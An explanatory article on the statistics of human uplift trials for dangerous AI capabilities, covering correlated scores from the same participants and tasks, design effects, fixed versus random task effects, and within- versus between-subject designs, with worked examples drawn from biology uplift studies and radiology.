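# Correlated participants and tasks in human uplift studies of dangerous AI capabilities

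## What uplift trials measure, and why their data points are not independent

A human uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give participants tasks and let some of them use an AI model while the others use only the internet. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' scores. In studies of dangerous capabilities, the tasks stand in for steps towards a weapon. Participants may answer written questions on virology, write a plan for an attack, or spend weeks working with a harmless virus in a laboratory. Developers and governments use the results to judge whether a model would help untrained people cause mass harm and what safeguards it needs.

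Uplift trials often collect many scores from few people. If ten participants each answer twenty questions, the trial produces two hundred scores, but they provide far less evidence than two hundred independent scores would, because scores from the same person tend to be correlated. Analysts who ignore this correlation will mistake chance for uplift more often than they think, and planners who ignore it will expect a small trial to detect gains that it would usually miss.

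Uplift is the average score with AI minus the average score without it, so it depends on the baseline. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, compare performance with AI access against what people would have achieved without it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study led by Amazon researchers of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons planning, use public tools as the baseline. By that definition, a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found provides no uplift, however alarming its answers look. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such studies, avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presupposes an improvement, although measured uplift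 can be zero or negative.

### Why benchmark scores do not settle the matter

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that a model answers on its own. Benchmarks could once help rule out risk, because a model that did worse than experts on biology questions seemed unlikely to turn a novice into an expert. By early 2025 that argument was failing. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, cites OpenAI's o3 model, which outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

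A high benchmark score does not show that a novice with the model is dangerous, though. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks, because benchmarks leave out manual skill and know-how learned only by doing. Benchmarks also leave out the user, so they can understate or overstate what a novice can do with a model. A person can question several models for hours and check one against another, which a single-question test does not capture, but can also fail to draw out what a model is able to provide. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them.

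Evaluations now also carry legal and commercial weight. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU AI Act mandates them for frontier models, that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 impose reporting duties, and that developers have set their own thresholds. *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes a laboratory trial that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, is funding with the non-profit Sentinel Bio to map misuse risks and guide safeguards. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, funded *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) through its own research programme, and OpenAI provided model access.

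According to METR, the 153-person trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it ran. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had anywhere from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. When people are this hard to recruit and supervise, the obvious way to collect more data is to give each of them more tasks, but results from the same person are not independent.

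### Trials, red teams and oversight experiments

An uplift trial, in the strict sense, randomly assigns participants to work with or without AI and estimates how much better, on average, people of a certain kind do with it. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who do not, but it does not make several scores from one person independent.

In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker and try to get harmful material out of a model or build a workable plan with its help, usually to discover the worst that can happen. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations rates such exercises as effective for exploring new risks. Gupta and colleagues value them as existence proofs, since one alarming plan shows that such a plan is possible, but do not consider them a stable basis for estimating uplift across a population. *Principles and Guidelines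 for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats red-teaming as a method without randomised participants, but a red-team exercise can also be a randomised controlled comparison. Gupta and colleagues describe one in which the research organisation RAND randomly assigned 15 red-team cells to work with or without a language model. RAND randomised teams rather than individuals, which affects how one counts the data.

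In experiments on AI-assisted oversight, researchers hope to find uplift, because it would mean that AI helps people oversee other AI systems. Participants judge an AI system's work, for example by deciding whether its answer is correct or whether its code hides a flaw. Some have help from another AI and others do not. Participants can miss a real fault or raise a false alarm, and a success rate alone may not distinguish these errors. The most similar established studies are in medicine. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes studies in which radiologists or pathologists interpret images, a common way to test software meant to assist their decisions.

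### Where the dependence comes from

Two scores are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other once the overall averages are known. Scores from the same participant are almost never independent, because someone who reads carefully, remembers some school chemistry and knows how to question a chatbot has those advantages on every task. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, ten participants without a science background worked through many written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, while 47 participants with scientific training typically completed one task each. A hundred answers from the first group would give much less information about people in general than a hundred answers from a hundred people recruited like the second group.

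Scores on the same task are correlated across participants. A badly worded or very hard question lowers everyone's score. The help that AI gives varies by task, and this affects everyone in the AI arm. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong DNA sequences for cloning. Tasks can also depend on one another. Participants in that trial had to pass a pipetting test before moving on to the later tasks, so one failure could keep someone from scoring on several tasks.

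Sharing equipment, a session or a team can also make participants' results correlated. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, gives the example of a participant who contaminates a laboratory hood and ruins the samples of whoever uses it next. A broken incubator or a slow network connection would affect everyone in a session. Teammates pool what they know, so a five-person team that hands in one plan has produced one result. People who sit near each other talk, which can make their scores more alike and, if information passes from the AI arm to the internet arm, shrink the measured uplift.

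Graders are easier to overlook as a source of correlation. A strict grader who marks thirty plans lowers all thirty scores. Blinding prevents graders from favouring one arm, but does not make them less strict. Gupta and colleagues had experts rate each step of each plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, so a single plan received many scores. Some participants in that study also wrote a plan without AI on one day and revised it with AI on another, so they appear in the data twice.

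The same problem arises in radiology when several doctors read the same scans. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* calls this design multi-reader multi-case (MRMC), and statisticians in the field have developed methods that account for readers and cases together. Still, some radiology studies don't account for the overlap. A commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* objects that 11 radiologists read many of the same 50 cases, but the study tested their more than 16,000 findings as though each were independent, probably overstating the significance of its results.

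The subject has had less attention in AI evaluation. Paskov and colleagues left statistical validity out of their framework because the practitioners they interviewed described other difficulties, such as choosing a fair control condition or keeping the model unchanged during the study. Those practitioners may have been handling the statistics well, but with samples of this size it would be unwise to assume so.

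### Ten people, twenty questions

Suppose ten people each answer 20 questions with AI access, and together they get 100 of the 200 right. The estimated success rate is 50%. How far might it be from the rate a much larger group of similar people would achieve?

The usual measure is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value if researchers repeated the study many times with fresh participants. For 200 independent right-or-wrong answers, it would be about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 43% to 57%. If the standard error is right, intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies.

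Here it is not right, and the intraclass correlation tells us by how much. This number is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between people:

intraclass correlation = variance between people / (variance between people + remaining variance)

The intraclass correlation is the correlation between two answers picked at random from the same person. If it is zero, knowing who gave an answer doesn't help predict whether the answer is right. When it is one, each person gets everything right or everything wrong, so asking someone a second question gives no new information.

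To see what the correlation does, take one person's average over m answers. If the answers were independent, its variance would be the variance of a single answer divided by m. But each answer also moves with the m − 1 others from the same person, and adding up those shared movements multiplies the variance by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

Averaging over more people does not remove this factor, because it is present in every person's average. The effective sample size is the number of independent answers that would be equally informative, and it equals the number of answers divided by the design effect. With 20 questions per person and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the study's 200 answers give the same precision as about 30 independent answers (200 / 6.7).

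| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size (200 answers from 10 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 103 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 69 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 19 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 10 |

A correlation of 0.3 is fairly strong for right-or-wrong answers. If the average success rate is 50%, people's underlying success rates have a standard deviation of about 27 points, so one participant might succeed 25% of the time and another 75%. But even a correlation of 0.05, which few people would notice by looking at the data, reduces the effective sample size by nearly half. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to report intraclass correlations for clustered designs, which would also let the next team plan with a measured value instead of a guess.

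Asking each person more questions adds little to the effective sample size. Doubling the questions to 40 per person raises it from 30 to about 31, and no number of questions could raise it above 33. Doubling the number of people instead would raise it to 60.

The correct standard error is about 9 points, which gives a confidence interval of about 32% to 68%. The interval should be a little wider, about 29% to 71%, because ten people give only a rough estimate of how much people differ.

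### Significance, power and null results

In the same example, a second arm of ten other people answers the same 20 questions with internet access only. The p-value is the probability of a difference between the arms at least as large as the one observed if AI access had no effect. A difference is customarily called statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, although *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. An analyst who counts 200 independent answers in each arm will declare any gap of more than about 10 points significant at 0.05. With an intraclass correlation of 0.3, luck in who landed in which arm produces a gap that large about 45% of the time, rather than the 5% the analyst assumes.

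Power is the probability that a study will find a significant effect if an effect of a stated size exists. Suppose that AI access truly adds 20 points. The same analyst would calculate a power of about 98% when planning the study. With the correct standard error it is about 34%, so that two such studies in three would miss the effect. The minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%, moves from about 14 points to about 36. (These figures hold for arms made up of different people. If each person works both with and without AI, as Zhang and colleagues' group of ten did, general skill enters both sides of the comparison and largely cancels out.)

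A null result, meaning one that is not statistically significant, is weak evidence that AI makes no difference if the study's power is only 34%. The confidence interval is a better guide. Hong and colleagues' main result was null, but the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The design effect formula accounts only for clustering by person, not by team, session, grader or task. If a thousand people all answer the same single question, m equals 1, the design effect equals 1, and the effective sample size is 1,000. Researchers could then estimate the success rate on that question very precisely, but they would learn almost nothing about other questions in biology. If the result is meant to generalize to other tasks, the variance formula needs separate terms for people and for tasks.

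## Deciding which people and tasks the result should speak for

Suppose 25 people with AI access and 25 with only the internet attempt the same six biology tasks, and the AI group does better. An analyst could conclude that AI helps people like these with those six tasks, or that it helps them with biology in general. The claim about biology in general needs a wider margin of error, because another six biology tasks might have produced a different average effect.

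Statisticians describe this as a choice between fixed and random effects. Tasks are fixed when the conclusions concern only the tasks in the study, and random when those tasks stand for a larger population, such as all the laboratory problems a novice might meet. The same distinction applies to participants, and trials almost always treat them as random because hardly anyone wants to know only about the particular volunteers. With tasks, analysts often make the choice without noticing. A common analysis averages each participant's scores across tasks and compares the two groups' averages with a t-test. This treats the tasks as fixed, even if the paper draws conclusions about biology tasks in general.

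### A mistake with a long history

Psychologists who study language encountered this problem decades ago. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* explains it with two possible titles for the same brain-imaging paper. According to the first, a brain region reacts more to "chair" and "tree" than to "run" and "speak", and according to the second, it reacts more to nouns than to verbs. An analysis that treats the words as fixed supports only the first title, although almost any researcher would choose the second.

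The psycholinguist Edmund Coleman complained about this in the 1960s, and in 1973 Herbert Clark named it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson used simulations to study tests that allow for differences between participants but not between words, or the reverse. In extreme cases, these tests produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended. At that rate, a test meant to give false positives in 5% of experiments where there is no real effect would give them in at least half.

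The warnings had limited effect outside the study of language. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny showed that social psychologists were making the same mistake with photographs of faces and other stimuli. They partly blamed the standard analysis-of-variance procedures, which make it awkward to treat both people and stimuli as random. Their solution was the mixed model, a regression that estimates several sources of random variation together. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017), they worked out the formulas for a family of designs. They suspect that many failed replications in psychology come from ignoring variation between stimuli.

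Radiologists face the choice openly, because their software asks for it. The sample-size program that Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe makes the user say whether readers, cases or both are random. In the terms of an uplift trial, the options support these claims:

| Participants | Tasks | Claim the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Fixed | People recruited this way gain, on average, on these particular tasks |
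| Random | Random | People recruited this way gain, on average, on tasks of this kind |
| Fixed | Random | These particular people gain, on average, on tasks of this kind |

Hillis and Schartz also ask authors to state which populations their conclusions cover and why they chose that analysis, and complain that authors too often leave this out. An uplift report could do this in a sentence or two, ideally written before anyone has seen the data.

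### The model and the variance of the difference

The choice matters because it decides which sources of variation go into the standard error. A simple model of one participant's score on one task is

score = condition + participant + task + condition-by-participant + condition-by-task + remainder

The condition term is the average score with AI or without it. Every other term is a deviation from that average, and the variance of each kind of deviation is a variance component. The values in this table are invented and assume that tasks are scored from 0 to 10.

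| Source of variation | Symbol | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Participant: some people do better on everything | V_P | 1.2 |
| Condition by participant: AI helps some people more than others | V_CP | 0.3 |
| Task: some tasks are harder for everyone | V_T | 1.0 |
| Condition by task: AI helps more with some tasks than others | V_CT | 0.25 |
| Remainder: a person's good or bad day on one task, marking errors and so on | V_E | 2.5 |

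If two separate arms each have J people, and everyone does the same K tasks, the average score in each arm has three sources of error.

A participant's own terms, V_P and V_CP, are present in all K of that person's scores, so only averaging over people reduces them, to (V_P + V_CP)/J. Everyone in the arm shares the task terms, so only averaging over tasks reduces those, to (V_T + V_CT)/K. The remainder is independent for each score, so it shrinks to V_E/(JK).

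Next, subtract one arm's average from the other's. Both arms do the same tasks, so a hard task lowers both averages equally and V_T cancels. V_CT doesn't cancel, because it describes how a task behaves differently with and without AI. The participant terms don't cancel either, since the arms contain different people. Each of the remaining errors occurs once in each arm, independently, and the variances of independent errors add up. That gives

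variance of the difference = 2 × [(V_P + V_CP)/J + V_CT/K + V_E/(JK)]

The standard error is its square root. If the tasks are fixed, the term V_CT/K drops out. The uplift on those six tasks is then exactly what the analyst wants to know, and its variation from task to task is part of the answer and no longer a source of error. (When people work in both conditions, V_P cancels as well, which changes the formula.)

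Judd and colleagues give an equivalent formula, but they code the two conditions as +1 and −1, which makes their condition-by-task variance half of V_CT. The value to enter here in the online power calculator that accompanies their paper is therefore 0.125, not 0.25.

### A worked example

With 25 people per arm and six tasks, treating the tasks as random gives

2 × [1.5/25 + 0.25/6 + 2.5/150] = 2 × [0.0600 + 0.0417 + 0.0167] ≈ 0.237

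and a standard error of about 0.49 points. With fixed tasks the middle term goes, the variance is about 0.153, and the standard error is 0.39. An analyst who treats all 150 scores in each arm as independent would add up all five components, get 5.25, and calculate 2 × 5.25/150 = 0.07, for a standard error of 0.26. That last figure is wrong for any claim worth making, whereas 0.49 and 0.39 are both right, for different claims.

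Suppose the AI arm scores 0.9 points higher. The 95% confidence interval for the six tasks runs from about 0.1 to 1.7, so AI helped with them. For tasks of this kind in general, the interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.9, so the evidence that AI helps falls just short of significance. Someone who reports the first interval but makes claims about biology in general overstates the precision of the evidence for those claims.

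More participants help with one of these intervals much more than with the other:

| Participants per arm | Standard error, random tasks | Standard error, fixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Unlimited | 0.29 | 0 |

With random tasks, the standard error never falls below √(2 × V_CT/K), here √(0.5/6) = 0.29, however many participants the study has. This is because the true uplift varies between tasks, in this example with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.25), or about 0.71 points. If the average uplift across all such tasks were 0.9 points, AI would lower scores on roughly one task in ten. A study with a million participants would measure the uplift on its six tasks almost perfectly, but the average would still depend on which six tasks were drawn.

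This also limits power. Judd and colleagues plot power against the number of participants for studies with 8 or 32 stimuli, and the curves level off at a maximum. In the example, the minimum detectable effect would be about 1.0 point even with unlimited participants, because six tasks also give only a rough estimate of how much uplift varies. Twelve tasks would lower the minimum standard error to 0.20, and 24 tasks would lower it to 0.14.

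A large trial can therefore be more misleading than a small one if it uses the wrong standard error. Suppose AI makes no difference on average across biology tasks, and researchers repeatedly draw six tasks and run a trial. If they treat the tasks as fixed but make claims about biology, they will find a significant effect about 11% of the time with 25 people per arm and about 68% of the time with 1,000. Most of those findings would be true of the six tasks, since AI does help or hinder people on some of them, but not of biology tasks on average.

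Repeating the trial with the same tasks wouldn't expose the error. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that replications use new but comparable stimuli as well as new people, so that an oddity of the original set isn't mistaken for a general result. This is awkward for AI developers, who have good reason to keep their tasks the same when they compare one model with the next. A fixed set of tasks is fine for tracking changes between models on those tasks, but running more trials with it doesn't increase the number of tasks sampled.

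### When fixed tasks are the right choice

The case for treating tasks as fixed is strongest when they are the steps of one threat pathway. Building a virus from its genetic sequence requires growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Researchers who test those steps chose them because the pathway requires them, rather than sampling them at random, so it would be strange to widen the margin of error because a different sample might have left out cell culture. If the question is whether AI helps novices through this pathway, the study already includes all the tasks that matter.

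When the tasks are steps in a pathway, though, the average score may be the wrong outcome, because a person who does very well on two steps but fails the third has no virus. Hong and colleagues defined their main outcome as success on all three core steps, so each participant was counted as either succeeding or failing. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Analyzing that outcome requires no term for variation between tasks, and the result applies to that particular sequence.

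Even when the tasks are treated as fixed, a result strictly applies only to the versions tested. A step such as growing cells can take many forms, and a trial tests one, with a particular cell line, set of supplies and pass mark. Hong and colleagues simplified the cloning task, supplied the laboratory and materials, and had to use a harmless virus. They also lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial had ended, though before they knew who had been in which arm. Applying the result to the dangerous versions takes expert judgement about how similar they are to the ones tested, and no standard error includes the chance that this judgement is wrong.

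A middle case arises when researchers pick six of a pathway's ten steps at random. The tasks are then a sample, but from a small, finite population. The task term V_CT/K is multiplied by 1 − 6/10, because the study already covers six of the ten steps. In the example, the standard error would be about 0.43, between the values for fixed and random tasks.

### When the tasks stand for something larger

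Claims about biology, hacking or "dangerous capabilities" in general require an analysis that treats tasks as random. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI substantially helps novices with biological tasks that used to require trained practitioners, a claim that extends beyond the questions they tested. Their results also suggest that the effect of AI can vary widely between tasks. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical work with pathogens, the average score was 0.41 with AI and 0.10 without. On Long-Form Virology, a design exercise in several parts, it was 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without. An average across such different tasks depends heavily on which ones the researchers included.

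The number of tasks behind each average also varied widely. The pathogen test had 40 questions, with about two participants on each, while Long-Form Virology was a single exercise that 15 people attempted. With only one task, researchers cannot separate AI's effect on that task from its effect on tasks of that kind. The remedy is to use several instances of a category whenever they might differ, which Wells and Windschitl (1999) call stimulus sampling. Participants in Long-Form Virology received the key scientific paper along with the task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of what AI could have contributed, but other long virology exercises might not come with the paper.

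Treating tasks as random doesn't make them a random sample. Nobody has a list of all biology tasks to draw from. Researchers write tasks that are safe, quick to mark and neither too easy nor too hard, and some choose tasks because earlier models did badly on them. Radiology studies have the same problem. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a systematic review, found that 67% of studies selected their cases by criteria beyond the disease in question, and 11 deliberately picked difficult ones. The random-task standard error estimates how much the result would move if the same people wrote another set of tasks in the same way. If their way of writing tasks favours AI, every set will favour AI, and the standard error won't include that bias.

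So a team that wants to generalise should write down what population its tasks are a sample of, and how it chose them, before it runs the study. The description should be specific enough for other people to dispute, such as "troubleshooting questions that virologists wrote from their own laboratory experience" rather than "biology".

Hong and colleagues used the same data for both kinds of claim. After the trial, they fitted a model to all five tasks that allowed for differences between participants and between tasks. For the three core steps, the estimated ratio of success rates, AI to internet, was 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a new, "typical" task in the same field, the predicted ratio was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

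I would expect the interval for an unseen task to be much wider than the interval for tasks in the study, but it is hardly wider.

Five tasks carry little information about how much uplift varies from task to task, so the model's estimate of that variation probably depends heavily on its starting assumptions. The separate task estimates range from 0.85 for cloning to 1.58 for measuring RNA, but the interval for the RNA task alone runs from 0.57 to 4.43, so chance could explain the whole spread. The five tasks, which included a basic pipetting test, were also parts of one workflow, so it is hard to say what a "typical" task would be. The prediction is a reasonable summary under the model's assumptions, but it is weak grounds for ruling out a larger effect on some other task.

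### Whom the participants stand for

The same question about selection applies to participants. Treating them as random accounts for chance differences in who was recruited from among the people who answered the advertisements, but not for how those people differ from people who want to cause mass harm.

Hong and colleagues recruited around Boston through universities, social media and community events. Undergraduates made up 81% of their participants. Half of the group came from biological fields, but no one in the study had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The 127 who took a nonverbal reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with 100 for the general population. Their above-average reasoning probably raised success rates in both arms, since participants who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture.

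The trial found no sign that AI helped stronger reasoners more or less than others, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large difference. The benefit of AI, measured in odds, could have more than halved or more than doubled with each standard deviation of reasoning ability. A trial too small to detect a modest average uplift is very unlikely to show how that uplift differs between kinds of people.

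A motivated attacker would have some advantages over these recruits and some disadvantages. Participants were not allowed to study the tasks at home or email anyone for advice, and the trial stopped after eight weeks. An attacker could do both and continue for a year, but would have to find the laboratory and materials that the trial provided. Hong and colleagues caution against reading their result as an estimate of the worst case.

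The ten novices who answered most of the written questions for Zhang and colleagues had studied subjects such as English, film and sociology, and most were hourly staff who got no bonus for correct answers. Some participants in the study had tested language models before, so biology novices were not always new to AI. The group with scientific training did the coding tasks and Long-Form Virology instead, so nobody can tell whether the lack of uplift on Long-Form Virology was due to the task or the people. Giving both groups a few of the same tasks would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

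Sometimes a study has too few participants to support conclusions about anyone else. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about readers in general, and suggest treating readers as fixed when there are fewer. The conclusions should then cover only the readers studied, which is easy to forget. *Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) re-examined a well-known comparison of an AI model with four radiologists who looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays. The original analysis had found the model significantly better, but it ignored how much radiologists differ. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.77 and the radiologists 0.73, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.83 once the variation between them was included, so the comparison is not convincing evidence that the model beats radiologists in general.

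Treating participants as fixed makes sense only if the same people work both with and without AI, just as the same radiologists often read both kinds of scan in studies that compare two. In a trial with separate arms, even if the conclusions concerned only the 50 people who took part, chance would still have decided which of them got AI, so the difference between the arms would include differences between people.

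## Assigning people, tasks and conditions

The standard error of 0.49 points in the worked example came from two separate groups of 25 people. Researchers could instead have all 50 people work both with and without AI, or give different tasks to different groups. The design determines which sources of variation cancel out of the uplift estimate, so the same 50 people can produce a much more precise estimate under one design than under another, though the more precise designs can also fail in more ways.

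### Four designs

In these grids each row is a person and each column is a task. "AI" means that the person had AI as well as the internet, and "Web" means the internet only. In a trial with separate arms, each person stays in one condition:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Person 2 | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Person 3 | Web | Web | Web | Web |
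| Person 4 | Web | Web | Web | Web |

People can also work in both conditions on different tasks. Some do tasks 1 and 2 with AI and tasks 3 and 4 without, and the rest do the reverse, so every task appears equally often in each condition. Psychologists call this a counterbalanced design:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | AI | AI | Web | Web |
| Person 2 | AI | AI | Web | Web |
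| Person 3 | Web | Web | AI | AI |
| Person 4 | Web | Web | AI | AI |

In a fully crossed design, everyone does every task twice, once in each condition:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | AI + Web | AI + Web | AI + Web | AI + Web |
| Person 2 | AI + Web | AI + Web | AI + Web | AI + Web |
| Person 3 | AI + Web | AI + Web | AI + Web | AI + Web |
| Person 4 | AI + Web | AI + Web | AI + Web | AI + Web |

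Full crossing is common in radiology, where a doctor can reread a scan some weeks later with little memory of it. Wen and Gallas (2023) point out in *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs* that even there it is impractical when readings take a long time or the work spans several sites. They extend one kind of reader analysis to studies with any pattern of missing readings. In an uplift trial, the obstacle to full crossing is usually memory, because someone who has worked out why a cell culture died can't approach the same problem fresh, with or without AI.

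Finally, each group of people can have its own block of tasks, which statisticians call a split-plot design:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Task 7 | Task 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | AI | AI | Web | Web | | | | |
| Person 2 | Web | Web | AI | AI | | | | |
| Person 3 | | | | | AI | AI | Web | Web |
| Person 4 | | | | | Web | Web | AI | AI |

Splitting participants into two blocks with different tasks doubles the number of tasks a study covers without giving anyone more work. In an example from Judd and colleagues, 30 people each respond 15 times. The study covers 15 tasks if everyone shares the same ones, and 45 if participants are split into three blocks.

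### What 50 people can show under each design

Suppose N people each do half of K tasks with AI and the other half without, in a counterbalanced design. A participant who scores two points above average on everything raises the AI average and the internet average by the same amount. General skill, V_P, therefore cancels out of the uplift. V_CP doesn't. V_T still cancels, since equal numbers of people meet each task in each condition. The remainder counts for slightly more than one might expect, because each condition now has only NK/2 scores. The result is

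variance of the difference = 2 × [V_CP/N + V_CT/K + 2V_E/(NK)]

With the invented values from the previous section, 50 people and six tasks, this is

2 × [0.3/50 + 0.25/6 + 5/300] = 2 × [0.0060 + 0.0417 + 0.0167] ≈ 0.129

and the standard error falls from 0.49 to 0.36. Two separate arms would need about 85 people each to match it, or 170 in total. That is 3.4 times as many people for the same precision, and the ratio grows as general skill accounts for more of the variation. In simulations based on field experiments in economics, *Statistical Power of Within and Between-Subjects Designs in Economic Experiments* (2014) found that separate arms needed four to eight times as many people.

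The same arithmetic covers the other designs:

| Design, with 50 people | Different tasks | Scores collected | Standard error, random tasks | Standard error, fixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate arms | 6 | 300 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Both conditions, different tasks | 6 | 300 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Fully crossed | 6 | 600 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Five blocks, both conditions in each | 30 | 300 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

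Full crossing takes twice the work for a small gain. The gain would be larger if much of the remaining variation came from people being consistently good or bad at particular tasks, since that would cancel too. If people have time for twelve attempts, giving them twelve different tasks in a counterbalanced design would produce a standard error of 0.27, lower than if they did six tasks twice.

Blocks only add more tasks, so they help a great deal when the tasks represent a larger population and not at all when the tasks are fixed. The benefit of adding tasks is also limited. If each person had six tasks of their own, 300 in all, the standard error would still be 0.25, because each task would appear in only one condition and its difficulty would no longer cancel out between conditions.

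Counterbalancing increases statistical power only if the analysis accounts for it. Suppose half the participants have AI for tasks 1 to 3, the other half have it for tasks 4 to 6, and tasks 1 to 3 are harder. The first group will show too little uplift and the second too much. These errors cancel in the average, but a simple paired t-test treats the difference between the groups as noise. *On the use of counterbalanced designs in cognitive research* (1995) reports that researchers routinely lose power this way. Including each task in the model, or at least which tasks each person did with AI, avoids this loss.

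### What working in both conditions can cost

The formula assumes that having AI on one task doesn't affect how someone performs on the next. *Selecting a Within- or Between-Subject Design for Mediation* calls this the assumption of no carry-over. It is implausible in an uplift trial, because a novice who spends a morning with a chatbot learns which databases to search and what a sensible protocol looks like, and still knows these things when working without it in the afternoon.

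A simple practice effect, where everyone does better in the second half, cancels out if half the participants start with AI and half start without, because each condition gets the same boost. Carry-over that runs in only one direction doesn't cancel. Suppose the true uplift is 0.9 points, and people who start with AI learn enough to score 0.6 points higher on their later unaided tasks. That applies to half the participants, so the average unaided score rises by 0.3 and the measured uplift shrinks to 0.6, a bias that a larger sample would not correct.

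One safeguard is to analyse only the first half of each person's work, before anyone switches conditions. If each task appears equally often in both conditions during that half, this gives a clean comparison of separate arms with three tasks per person, and a standard error of about 0.52 in the example. Researchers should decide in advance which analysis is the main one, rather than test for carry-over first and then choose. That test compares the overall scores of different people, so differences in general skill don't cancel out and the test will miss a good deal of carry-over.

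It is worse if everyone completes the conditions in the same order. When participants in the study by Gupta and colleagues revised their unaided plans with AI, they also had a first draft and a second day, so it is impossible to tell from their data how much each of the three helped.

Participants' effort can also change with the condition. People who have just lost a helpful tool may try less hard, or try harder to prove a point. Judd and colleagues add that people who see both conditions may guess what the study is about. Participants in separate arms have less to compare, but those in the internet arm can still become discouraged if they know that others have AI.

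In any design, the measured uplift can shrink if participants with AI pass information to participants without it. Participants can also use AI when they aren't allowed to. Separate arms make the ban easier to enforce, because researchers can block AI sites on one set of computers for the whole study.

Separate arms are usually safer for long laboratory work, where participants learn a lot as they go and cannot repeat a task, even though this design needs more participants. The counterbalanced design works much better for short written questions on unrelated subjects.

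### METR's trial of software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that shows what a study needs in order to have the same people work in both conditions. The trial covered ordinary programming and measured time rather than success.

The participants were 16 experienced developers. They worked on open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. They listed real bugs and features that needed work and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and each took about two hours. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with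 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

The tasks took 19% longer when AI was available. METR (2026) gives the confidence interval as 2% to 39%. The participants had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%.

Every developer had their own tasks and did each one once, so a task's difficulty did not cancel. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were a little harder. Developers had forecast 116 minutes for them without AI, against 106 for the others. The raw averages would have shown a slowdown of 34%. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted

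log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI) + error

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The estimated slowdown is exp(b) − 1. Because the forecasts came before the coin flips, the assignment could not have influenced them, and they predicted the real times fairly well. An uplift trial could do the same with a pretest, or with experts' ratings of how hard each task is.

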